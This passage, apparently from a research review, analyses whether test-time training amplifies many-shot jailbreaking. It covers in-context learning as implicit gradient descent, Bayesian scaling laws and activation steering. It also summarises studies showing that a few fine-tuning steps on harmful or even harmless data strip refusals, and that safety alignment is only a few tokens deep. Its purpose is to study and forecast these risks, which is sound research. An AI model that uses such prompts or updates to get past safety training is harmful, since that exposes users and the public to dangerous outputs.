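w₁ · x = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

An attention layer reading the same examples computes a key and a value for each one, and a query for the new input. It scores each key by its inner product with the query, then adds up the values, weighted by those scores. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention uses the scores directly. With x_i as the key, y_i as the value, x as the query and η as a final scaling factor, the layer's output is η Σ y_i (x_i · x), the same expression as before.

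For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the answers 2 and 3, and η = 0.4. The gradient step gives w₁ = (2, 1.2), which predicts 4.4 for the new input (1, 2). In the attention layer, the matches are 1 and 3, so the output is 0.4 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 3), which is also 4.4. The weights that fit both examples exactly, (2, 1), would predict 4, so one step comes close to the exact fit but doesn't reach it.

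Von Oswald and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the regression model can start from any weights W₀. However, they chose the attention weights by hand. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that real models have similar weights. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are much less sparse. The construction also needs a scaling factor that depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none.

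Training can produce weights that carry out a gradient step, without anyone setting them by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers from scratch on random regression problems, typically with ten examples each, and the layers' predictions matched those of a gradient step almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* then proved that, for one linear layer trained on such problems, the gradient-step solution achieves the lowest possible loss. But as Shen and colleagues point out, models in this line of work are trained on the same narrow kind of problem they are tested on, while language models learn from ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

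The theory also gives a curve. For a layer of this kind trained on random problems whose inputs are lists of d numbers, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, give the expected squared error after n examples as proportional to

(d + 1) / (n + d + 1) = (1 + n / (d + 1))^(−1)

This has the same form as the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried on harmful answers, with an exponent of 1 and no floor. The match is suggestive, but the formula here describes squared error on a regression problem, not the likelihood of a harmful answer. Its n also counts something different, the number of examples in a single gradient step. A system like End-to-End Test-Time Training takes more steps as the prompt gets longer, and the formula doesn't cover that.

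### Writing the context as a change in the weights

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from the other side, with a linear layer that gradient descent has already trained. Each training example x_i changes the layer's matrix by the product of an error signal e_i and the example itself, so the trained layer's output for a new input x is

(W₀ + ΔW) x = W₀x + Σ e_i (x_i · x)

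The last term is linear attention over the training examples. Read from right to left, the equation means that attention to examples in a prompt has the same effect as a change in the weights. Dai and colleagues call this the dual form of attention and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The derivation drops the softmax, so the result is an approximation for real attention. Even with linear attention, the algebra doesn't ensure that the implied change in the weights reduces any loss. An example's value vector takes the place of the error signal, and the identity holds whatever that vector is.

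Dai and colleagues therefore ran experiments on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification tasks. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the model's context with training the model on the same examples in the same order, one step per example. Putting the examples in context corrected more than 85% of the mistakes that training corrected. Both methods also changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

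The effects were much less alike in size. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after training on them and 92.7% after reading them. If a single pass of training has so much less effect than reading, a forecast that treats a gradient step as another reading of the prompt could be far too high.

The similarity itself may not mean much either. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, show that two large, unrelated random changes can score 0.25 on the measure Dai and colleagues used. With a corrected measure, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10, and untrained networks, which can't learn in context, scored about as high. But on a second measure, of attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than an untrained one on three of five tasks.

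Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes its context, each layer depends only on the layers below it, while the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token, and the similarity rose to 0.17, which is still low.

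### An exact result that keeps the softmax

A newer result does not need linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. Call the attention output for a token a when the examples are absent and a + δ when they are present. To get the same result without the examples, the MLP needs a changed matrix that satisfies

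(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, exactly the missing part. ΔW has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A gradient step on a single token changes a matrix by the same kind of product. The proof works for any attention layer and for other kinds of layer that take in context. Dherin and colleagues extended it to stacks of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer Transformer trained on regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the block design of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

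This exactness is of limited use for forecasting, though, because the weight change depends on a and δ, which differ for every token. A many-shot prompt therefore corresponds to a different weight change for each token of an answer and for each request, while a real update is one change that has to work for every token and request. Dherin and colleagues found that a single averaged change could approximate the separate ones, but they tested this only on a one-layer model doing regression.

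They also write the changes as a series of gradient steps, one for each token of context, but acknowledge that this establishes little, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way with a suitable choice of loss. Their better evidence is a comparison with real training on regression examples, in which the implicit changes and the actual gradients pointed in similar directions. The theorem proves that some change in the weights would reproduce the effect of the context, but not that training on the context would find that change.

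### Examples beyond the attention window

End-to-End Test-Time Training offers evidence that doesn't depend on any theory of what attention does. Its models attend only to the last 8K tokens, so earlier examples can influence an answer mainly through the updated weights. If updates were a poor substitute for attending to earlier text, the models' predictions should get worse relative to those of a full-attention model as texts grow longer.

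Updates do not just repeat what the context already does. Tandon and colleagues tested models with 3 billion parameters on books, at lengths up to 128K tokens. The model with updates attended only to a window of recent tokens, yet its average loss was lower than that of a model with full attention, and its advantage was the same at 128K as at shorter lengths. A model with the same window but no updates did worst of all the designs at 128K. Most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens. Near the end of the text, where the final request of a many-shot prompt would be, the two models were almost level, although the window covered only about 6% of the text by then.

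The updates did not preserve everything. In one test, the model had to find a passkey hidden in 128K tokens of other text. The model with full attention found it 99% of the time, the model with updates 6%, and the model with the window alone 7%. The last two rates are about what one would expect if the model found the passkey only when it was inside the window.

A many-shot effect probably depends more on the repeated patterns that the updates keep than on the one-off details they lose. A passkey appears once and doesn't help predict the rest of the text. In a many-shot prompt, hundreds of examples repeat the same pattern, and learning it makes every later example easier to predict. Anil and colleagues found that varied examples could elicit harmful answers on a topic that none of them covered, so the model doesn't need to recall any particular example. In a safety-trained model of this design,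 examples would therefore probably still have an effect after leaving the window.

The loss results can't show how large that effect would be, because the test text was ordinary books and the models had no safety training to overcome. Average loss is also very insensitive to compliance. Suppose the choice between refusing and complying depends on a single token, and the probability of complying rises from 1% to 50%. The negative log-likelihood of that token falls by 3.9 nats, which is 0.02 nats per token averaged over a 200-token answer and about 0.00003 averaged over a 128K-token text. Tandon and colleagues treat a difference of 0.001 as insignificant, so two models could have effectively the same average loss over a long text and still respond very differently to a harmful request.

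### Which version of the claim a forecast needs

Deutch and colleagues distinguish two claims. In the regression work, a Transformer imitates gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only in its activations. Dai and colleagues make the stronger claim that reading examples resembles fine-tuning the Transformer itself. Test-time training changes the Transformer's own weights, so forecasting its effects requires something like the stronger claim, which has weaker evidence.

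Shen and colleagues tested this view directly on LLaMA-7B, with up to eight examples from four classification datasets. They compared the model's ten most probable next tokens after reading the examples with its ten most probable after training on them. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Training also needed far more examples than reading to reach similar accuracy. On news topics, accuracy was 42% after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512, and they describe the result with 512 as comparable to reading a few examples.

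That experiment trained for 200 passes over each small set of examples, enough to overfit badly. Systems that train during use take far fewer steps, so their updates might have effects closer to those of reading the same text in context.

Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of examples. Shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a model's answers, whereas a gradient averaged over all the examples is the same in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that one can train on the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had also tested step-by-step variants, which had some sensitivity to order but considerably less than in-context learning. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

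More recent work provides better but still incomplete evidence for the stronger claim. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's own earlier answers with a score for each. In five open models, answers with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.74 on reading and mathematics tasks, and shuffling the scores removed the effect. They also report that reading the scored answers and training on them shift the model's output in similar directions. This is the kind of evidence the claim needs, but it doesn't show how large the two shifts are, and a many-shot prompt has no scores. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes that prompting often outperforms fine-tuning and tries to make gradient updates behave more like prompts, which there would be little need to do if ordinary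 updates already behaved that way.

### Counting the examples twice, or only once

Even if the equivalence holds well enough to use, it supports two different forecasts for a system that both reads a many-shot prompt and trains on it. The update might act like a second copy of the examples, so the model behaves as if it had read twice as many. Or it might just store what the context already provides, and so matter only for examples the model can no longer see.

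On the illustrative curve from earlier, with C = 6, α = 0.3 and no floor, a frozen model that reads 256 examples complies 32% of the time. If training on those examples has the same effect as reading them a second time, the model complies as if it had read 512, or 40% of the time. If the update only substitutes for the context, the rate stays at 32%. A model whose attention window holds just the last 40 examples complies 14% of the time without updates and up to 32% with them. So even pure substitution could more than double the compliance rate in a system with a short window, though it adds nothing in one with full attention.

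The regression models allow either outcome. Suppose the correct prediction is 1, the model starts at 0, and reading and training each cover half the distance on their own. In the version that starts from zero weights, the attention output doesn't depend on the trained weights, so the two contributions add up to 1. In the general version, the attention layer contains a copy of the starting weights W₀ and works from the remaining error. If training also changes this copy, reading covers only half of what is left, and the total is 0.75. If the system instead computes its gradient with the examples already in context, and reading them has covered 95% of the distance, there is hardly any error left to train on.

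Gozeten and colleagues work out what a real gradient step adds to a linear attention layer that also reads n examples. Training on k further examples reduces the error by an amount proportional to

k / (k + d) · d³ / (n + d)³

With k = d, the gradient step removes about 12% of the remaining error when the context holds d examples, but only 3% when it holds 3d. The benefit shrinks quickly as the context gets longer, which favours the view that updates repeat what the context already does. However, the benefit is larger when the new task differs more from the model's original training, as complying with harmful requests does for a safety-trained model. The theory also assumes that the gradient step uses different examples from those in the context, so it doesn't strictly cover a system that trains on its own context.

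Gozeten and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. After training on 1,000 rows, it needed only 200 rows in context to nearly match the accuracy it had with 1,000 before the training, so the update replaced most of the context the model had needed. But Tandon and colleagues found that updates lowered the loss of a 760-million-parameter model by 0.018 even when its attention window covered the whole text, so training on text the model can already see can add something. Some of that gain could come from the model's meta-learned starting weights, since the comparison model had ordinary ones.

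Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, give a reason why context and weight updates might substitute for each other. When the context already contains the information needed for a prediction, training may store less of it in the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, with eight documents in front of each question. Training with relevant documents made the models better at using helpful documents later, but worse at answering without documents. In separate tests on small models, longer contexts shrank the training gradients on two of four tasks. These experiments used ordinary training over many examples, so they apply to updates during use only by analogy.

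If the analogy holds, an update made while the compliant examples are in context might mostly teach the model to follow its context, and much of the effect would disappear once the prompt is removed. Which weights are updated could also matter. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only the MLPs, the models did better without documents, and when they trained only the attention layers, the models relied more on the documents. End-to-End Test-Time Training updates only MLPs, so it may store more of a many-shot prompt than an adapter on the attention layers would.

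## The view that updates move the starting point and context adds evidence

On a Bayesian account, examples in the prompt are evidence about how the assistant behaves, while a weight update changes how probable that behaviour is before the model reads any examples. The update therefore shifts the whole many-shot curve, and the harm it does depends heavily on how many examples are in the prompt. If a gradient step instead had the same effect as an example in the prompt, a weight update would move the model further along its existing curve.

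Researchers have tested this account on prompts and on direct changes to a model's internal activity. Whether it also holds for weight updates is much less certain.

### A prior, and evidence from each shot

Suppose a model has a safe mode, in which it usually refuses harmful requests, and a harmful mode, in which it usually complies. Before any examples appear in the context, the harmful mode has a small weight ρ, called the prior. Examples of compliance are more likely under the harmful mode, so by Bayes' theorem each one increases that mode's weight. The model's answer is a mixture of what the two modes would produce, in proportion to their current weights. The literature calls these weights beliefs, but the account doesn't depend on the model having beliefs.

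Let h be the probability that the harmful mode produces a compliant answer, and s the probability that the safe mode does. After n shots, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) + n · log(h / s)

The first term is the prior and the second is the evidence. If h is 0.9 and s is 0.3, each shot adds log 3, or about 1.1, and six shots are enough to overturn a prior of 0.25%. Claude 2.0 needed far more than that on harmful requests. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, therefore multiply n by an efficiency coefficient K, which they fit to the data. Their law for the probability of a compliant answer after n shots is

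P(n) = [ρ · h^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · s^(Kn+1)] / [ρ · h^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) · s^(Kn)]

The curve starts at ρh + (1 − ρ)s with no shots and climbs towards h. Unlike the ordinary power law, it has a sensible value at zero shots. It also has separate parameters for the prior, the value of each example and the ceiling, which suits it to describing an update. The derivation treats every example in the prompt as identical.

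### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law where they knew the right answer. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial sequences from five random processes, each standing for a task, then showed each model a series of short samples from one process. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which was correct because the training data drew on the five processes equally.

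The Bayesian law and its rivals fitted complete curves about equally well. They differed when Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law's error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law. But this advantage disappeared when they used the first 10% of the curve, where the power law did slightly better on average (0.042 against 0.044). A fuller version of the Bayesian law, with 31 parameters instead of the main version's 16, extrapolated worst of all, with an error of 0.182, so the main version's good result seems to owe as much to its simplification as to Bayes' theorem.

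The theories fit real models too similarly for the fits to show which is right. Arora and colleagues measured curves for seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning tasks, personality questions and harmful requests. The average errors ranged from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, not that they have shown language models to be Bayesian learners.

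The average also obscures how much the Bayesian law's error varied between tasks. It was between 0.008 and 0.11 on personality questions, but between 0.19 and 1.21 on harmful requests. An error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than the average probability being predicted. Part of the difference comes from dividing by a small average, which inflates the error. Still, the evidence for the Bayesian account is strongest on yes-or-no questions about personality and weakest on answering harmful requests, the behaviour that many-shot jailbreaking tries to produce.

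### What safety training changed in the fits

The comparison closest to a weight update is between Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning (Base) and after it (Instruct). Tuning lowered the prior on harmful behaviour but did not stop the model from learning that behaviour in context. With enough examples, the fitted belief in the harmful mode approached its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of each task, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues reported about the intercept.

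That would be the obvious conclusion if the other fitted values had stayed put, and they did not.

Once the evidence had convinced the model, its probability of giving the matching answer on the personality questions was between 0.53 and 0.63 in Base and between 0.98 and 1.0 in Instruct. On harmful requests, this probability fell from 0.85 in Base to 0.39 in Instruct. The efficiency K dropped by more than half on the personality questions and more than doubled on harmful requests. These parameters partly trade off against one another in a fit, so their individual values are somewhat uncertain. But the same fits that show safety training lowering the prior also show it changing nearly every other parameter.

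### Steering adds a constant

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the division of labour more directly by changing the prior and the evidence independently. They changed the prior with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at one layer while the model runs. To build the vector, they averaged the activations on answers that match a target persona, such as a psychopathic one, and subtracted the average on answers that don't. They then scaled the vector by a strength m, where a negative m reverses its direction.

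Their model of the log-odds of a persona-matching answer after N shots is

log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior without steering, a measures how much a unit of steering moves it, γ sets the scale of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. With α = 0, every example counts the same. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so it takes four times as many examples to double it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of shots at which the two answers are equally likely:

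N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five sets of yes-or-no persona questions, using 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots and 29 steering strengths. They averaged over 100 random prompts for each combination and fitted the 725 averages for each persona with four parameters. Steering toward the persona moved the in-context curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering against it moved the curve to the right. Predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

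They held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, at every prompt length, and predicted the results from the remaining strengths. This is a good test of whether steering adds a constant to the log-odds, but not of whether short prompts can predict long ones, because the fit always included prompts of up to 128 shots. A high overall correlation is also easier to achieve when many of the measured probabilities are near 1, as they were here. Predicting the location of the crossover is a stricter test, and there the correlations were 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the overall correlation was again 0.98, although that model took on the persona after only a few examples.

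The additive rule doesn't always hold. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, the log-odds no longer tracked the steering strength, and the answers drifted towards 50%, even in long prompts full of consistent examples. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

### Where the exponent comes from

Bayes' theorem does not make the hundredth example count for less than the first. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that for mixtures of regression problems, an ideal predictor's uncertainty about which type of problem it faces vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The log-odds of the correct type therefore grow steadily with the number of examples. Real language models accumulate evidence more slowly, and the N^(1−α) term describes this slower growth.

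The term comes from a study of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small Transformers on mixtures of simple tasks and asked when they would switch from a general strategy to one that memorises the training tasks. They treated the two strategies as hypotheses and the training data as evidence. An ideal learner would use every sample fully, but a network's loss falls towards its limit only as A/n^α after n updates. Adding up this remaining loss over N updates gives

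Σ A / n^α ≈ A / (1 − α) · N^(1−α)

which, after dividing by a constant, Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective number of samples the network has learned from. With three fitted parameters, the resulting model predicted the networks' outputs throughout training very closely.

In that derivation, N counts training updates. Bigelow and colleagues applied the same form to context by letting N count shots, reasoning that the loss also falls as a power law with the number of examples in a prompt. This is reasonable and evidently fits, but it is a discount added to Bayes' theorem to match what networks do.

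### Repetition and variety

One plausible reason for the discount is that the examples in a real prompt overlap. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, build this into a two-mode model of jailbreaking. Each harmful example adds evidence for the harmful mode, each harmless one subtracts some, and each pair of similar harmful examples incurs a penalty for redundancy:

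log-odds = prior + Σ evidence from harmful examples − Σ evidence from harmless examples − Σ redundancy of each harmful pair

Examples from different categories of harm overlap less, so the same number of them should add more evidence. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that with eight text examples, going from one category of harm to eight raised their attack's success rate from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Gemini 3.5. The rate also rose on the other five models. Their attack also perturbs its inputs and succeeded fairly often with no examples (11% on GPT-5.4), so these rates don't describe ordinary many-shot prompts. But the trend with variety agrees with what Anil and colleagues found.

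In their simplest formula, which omits the redundancy term, every harmful example adds the same amount, but in their measurements later examples seem to add less. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the text attack succeeded 21%, 44%, 53% and 62% of the time with 0, 4, 8 and 12 examples. In log-odds, the first four examples added 1.03, the next four 0.38 and the last four 0.35, so the total grew roughly with the square root of the number of examples. On all the other models, too, the later groups of four added less than the first. Converting to log-odds this way treats the success rate as the belief itself, which is only roughly right, but the results give some support for a discount outside the persona questions.

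The pairwise penalty also implies, oddly, that adding examples eventually lowers the total. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so if each example adds 0.5 and each pair subtracts 0.01, the total peaks at around 50 examples and then falls. Zhang and colleagues used at most 12 examples. Kim and colleagues did find ranges in which more examples lowered the success rate, but a fixed penalty per pair is too crude to take as the explanation.

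### The same update at different prompt lengths

Take a model whose log-odds of complying are

−6 + 0.75 · √N

and an update that adds 1.5 to the prior and changes nothing else. The numbers are invented, but the shape is the one Bigelow and colleagues fitted, with α = 0.5.

| Shots | Frozen model | After the update | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 3.6 |
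| 16 | 4.7% | 18% | 13.5 |
| 36 | 18% | 50% | 32 |
| 64 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 144 | 95% | 99% | 3.6 |

The update looks harmless when the prompt contains no examples. A tester who tried 100 harmful requests on the updated model would have a one in three chance of seeing no compliance. With 16 examples in the prompt, the update raises compliance from about one request in twenty to nearly one in five. It also lowers the number of examples needed for the model to comply half the time from 64 to 36. With more examples than that, the difference shrinks because the frozen model already complies most of the time. An update could therefore pass a safety test on bare requests and still do serious damage in a long conversation.

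The number of examples needed to match the update's effect grows with the number already in the prompt, because each further example adds less while the update's contribution stays the same. The update has the same effect as 4 examples when the prompt is empty, another 20 when it already contains 16, and another 36 when it contains 64. A shifted prior is present before the first example and remains after the examples are removed. If training on a prompt acted like a second reading of it, training on an empty prompt would add nothing. If the system keeps the update and drops the prompt, the model in the table returns to 1.1%, not 0.25%, and the next 16 examples raise it to 18% again.

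The shift could also be towards refusal. If the update lowered the prior by 1.5, the midpoint would move from 64 shots to 100.

### A shifted prior is not a shifted power-law intercept

The prior and the power law's intercept both describe a starting point, but changing them has different effects. If the power law has no floor, a change in its intercept multiplies the negative log-likelihood by the same factor at every number of shots. With a change in the prior, which adds a constant to the log-odds, that factor varies with the number of shots. In the example above, the update cuts the negative log-likelihood by 25% at zero shots, 44% at 16 and 71% at 64. A researcher who fitted power laws to the curves from before and after the update would find a larger exponent after it, and might report that training had made the model learn faster from its context, when only the prior had changed.

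The same problem arises in reverse with the higher intercept that Anil and colleagues found after safety training, which does not show that training only moves the prior. A higher intercept means that the negative log-likelihood is multiplied by a constant. While compliance is rare, the negative log-likelihood is nearly the log-odds with the sign reversed, so multiplying it would scale the evidence along with the prior. The two findings are broadly consistent but not equivalent.

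The two formulas also differ for long prompts. At 256 shots the frozen model in the example has log-odds of +6 and complies 99.8% of the time. Its negative log-likelihood falls more and more steeply on log-log axes, where a power law would be a straight line. This is a little awkward, because the discount was derived from a power law in the loss. Averaging over requests with different priors would flatten the curve, so the measured averages may not clearly distinguish the two formulas.

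### From steering to weight updates

Everything so far supports the claim that context adds evidence. The claim that a weight update moves the prior rests instead on an analogy with steering and on evidence from ordinary fine-tuning.

Take steering first. A steering vector is the same for every input. A weight update that changes a matrix by ΔW changes that matrix's output by ΔW·x, which depends on the input x. One can split this into an average part and a remainder:

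ΔW·x = ΔW·x̄ + ΔW·(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average input. The first part is a constant, and it acts just like a steering vector. The second part varies with the text, and it could change how much the model draws from each example, or make the update active in some contexts and not in others. If the first part dominates, the additive model should carry over. The size of an update doesn't reveal which part dominates.

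In an exploratory experiment, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed their steering vectors with examples already in the prompt. Adding even one example noticeably changed the vectors' direction, and the new vectors steered the model less than the originals when rescaled to the same length. They have no explanation for this. A system that trains on a many-shot prompt also computes its gradients with examples in context, so its update might likewise have less effect on a bare request than an update computed without examples.

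Fine-tuning is closer to the real case, and the evidence from it is mixed. Arora and colleagues took the toy models they had trained on five processes and trained them further on just one. A small amount of this supervised training moved the prior strongly towards the favoured process and left the models' knowledge of each process much the same. More training also degraded their knowledge of the other four. Arora and colleagues also tried preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two outputs relative to the worse. This changed the models' knowledge of every process, including the favoured one, and all the scaling laws fitted worse as training continued.

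Test-time training usually minimises a next-token loss, as supervised training does, so the more favourable result is the more relevant one. But it is hard to use for a forecast. The smallest amount of supervised training was equivalent to 1% of five passes over the original training data, far more than a few gradient steps on one prompt. The prior also jumped once training passed a threshold, rather than moving smoothly, and larger models needed more training to reach that threshold. A small shift after two steps would therefore be weak evidence about the shift after twenty.

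Other weight changes do affect the evidence term. Ackerman and Panickssery's training method made the many-shot curve almost flat, which no change to the prior could do.

The best theoretical reason for the view comes from Wurgaft and colleagues. In their model, training accumulates evidence for one strategy over another, and the resulting balance is the prior that the network brings to each new prompt. A test-time update would continue this process, making what the network has just read part of its starting point. Taken literally, their formula makes the effect of a few more steps negligible. With α = 0.5, an update that comes after a million others adds about a two-thousandth of what the first one did. But the formula describes steady training on a fixed mixture of tasks, and a prompt full of compliant answers is very different from the earlier training data, so there is little reason to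 expect that discount to hold. If it doesn't, the formula can't be used to estimate how far the prior would move.

Zhang and colleagues mention changing the prior as one way to defend a model, but set it aside because it requires retraining or fine-tuning. In a system that trains on its prompts, anyone who writes a prompt can change the prior during use.

Treating a harmful update as a shift of the prior is thus an inference, but it can be tested by freezing the model after a single update and comparing it with the original at 0, 16 and 64 shots. If the update moved only the prior, the gap in log-odds will be the same at all three. If the gap widens with more shots, the update has also changed how each example affects the model, and measurements on requests without examples will underestimate the harm by more than the table suggests.

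## The view that a few gradient steps do more harm than many examples

If an update moves a model's starting point, the danger depends on the size of the move, and fine-tuning research suggests it can be large. A few gradient steps on a handful of examples can undo safety training that used thousands of examples or more, while Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds of examples in its prompt before it complied often. On this view, the many-shot curve understates the danger because it measures how a model responds to prompted examples, which may be a poor guide to how easily training removes its refusals.

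### Fine-tuning on very little data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. Training on ten pairs raised the share of answers with the highest harm rating from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. For the Llama model, this took five gradient steps. With 50 pairs the rates were 87.0% and 80.3%, and 100 pairs added little more. By contrast, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers under many-shot jailbreaking was still rising at 205 examples.

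Harmless data also weakened safety training, but less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in the Llama model.

Later work found that much less harmless data could be enough. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reported high attack success rates on ten models after training on ten harmless question-answer pairs. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, and the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55%, so the training harmed much more than refusals, though they describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively limited. This result supports the argument in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned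 LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that the safety of fine-tuned models should be judged in light of what they can still do.

When Guo and colleagues used the same 100 examples to train an adapter instead of all the weights, attack success fell slightly, to 2.4%, and the knowledge score barely changed. Training the adapter on 5,000 examples raised attack success to 44.8%. Most systems that add test-time training to an existing chat model use adapters and take few steps, so ordinary text is probably a much smaller threat to them than the 75% figure suggests.

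Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the harmfulness of the training text matters less than the change in behaviour it teaches. Both harmful and harmless data can teach a model to comply where it used to refuse. In their experiments, data with no explicitly harmful answers had this effect only when it required a large enough change and the model could not make that change through a narrow, superficial shortcut. A many-shot prompt requires a large change by design, since every example shows compliance where the model would normally refuse.

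Some damage takes more than a few steps to appear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Stopping at step 8 avoided this while preserving what the models had learned about the task. A short test-time update might also stop early enough to avoid such damage, but refusals can disappear sooner than that.

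### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose a safety-trained model starts to answer 0.1% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. It then gives a complete harmful answer to 0.09% of requests. If training raises the share it starts to 50% and the share it finishes stays at 90%, the rate of complete harmful answers rises to 45%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the harmful subject or about how to write the rest of the answer.

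Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real models are roughly like this, and call it shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B without safety training answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully. When they made its answers begin with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look mostly safe by changing only how its answers begin. On harmful answers, the models with and without safety training differed most in their predictions of the first few tokens.

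They then fine-tuned the safety-trained version on 100 harmful pairs, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In log-odds, the first two steps added 2.9, the next two 2.4 and the last two 0.8. The steps also shrink in the one-parameter model, as compliance becomes less surprising. In the real model, the first few tokens had by far the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most on those tokens.

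An intervention gives better evidence than this correlation. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that it strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of an answer and allowed much more change in later tokens. The same harmful training left Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss, and Gemma 1.1 7B at 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. Both models could still learn ordinary tasks about as well as with the ordinary loss.

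Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training would concentrate on the opening. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training tends to continue it. The later tokens are already likely, so there is little left to learn from them. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that position is smaller than

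C · √(2ε)

where C limits how sensitive the network's raw outputs are to its weights. With ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is 0.14. But Lyu and colleagues treat a probability of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and at ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Their measurements on two Llama models are more useful than the theorem here. They show the probability of the next token rising sharply after the first few positions, in refusals and harmful answers alike.

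### How well the explanation has held up

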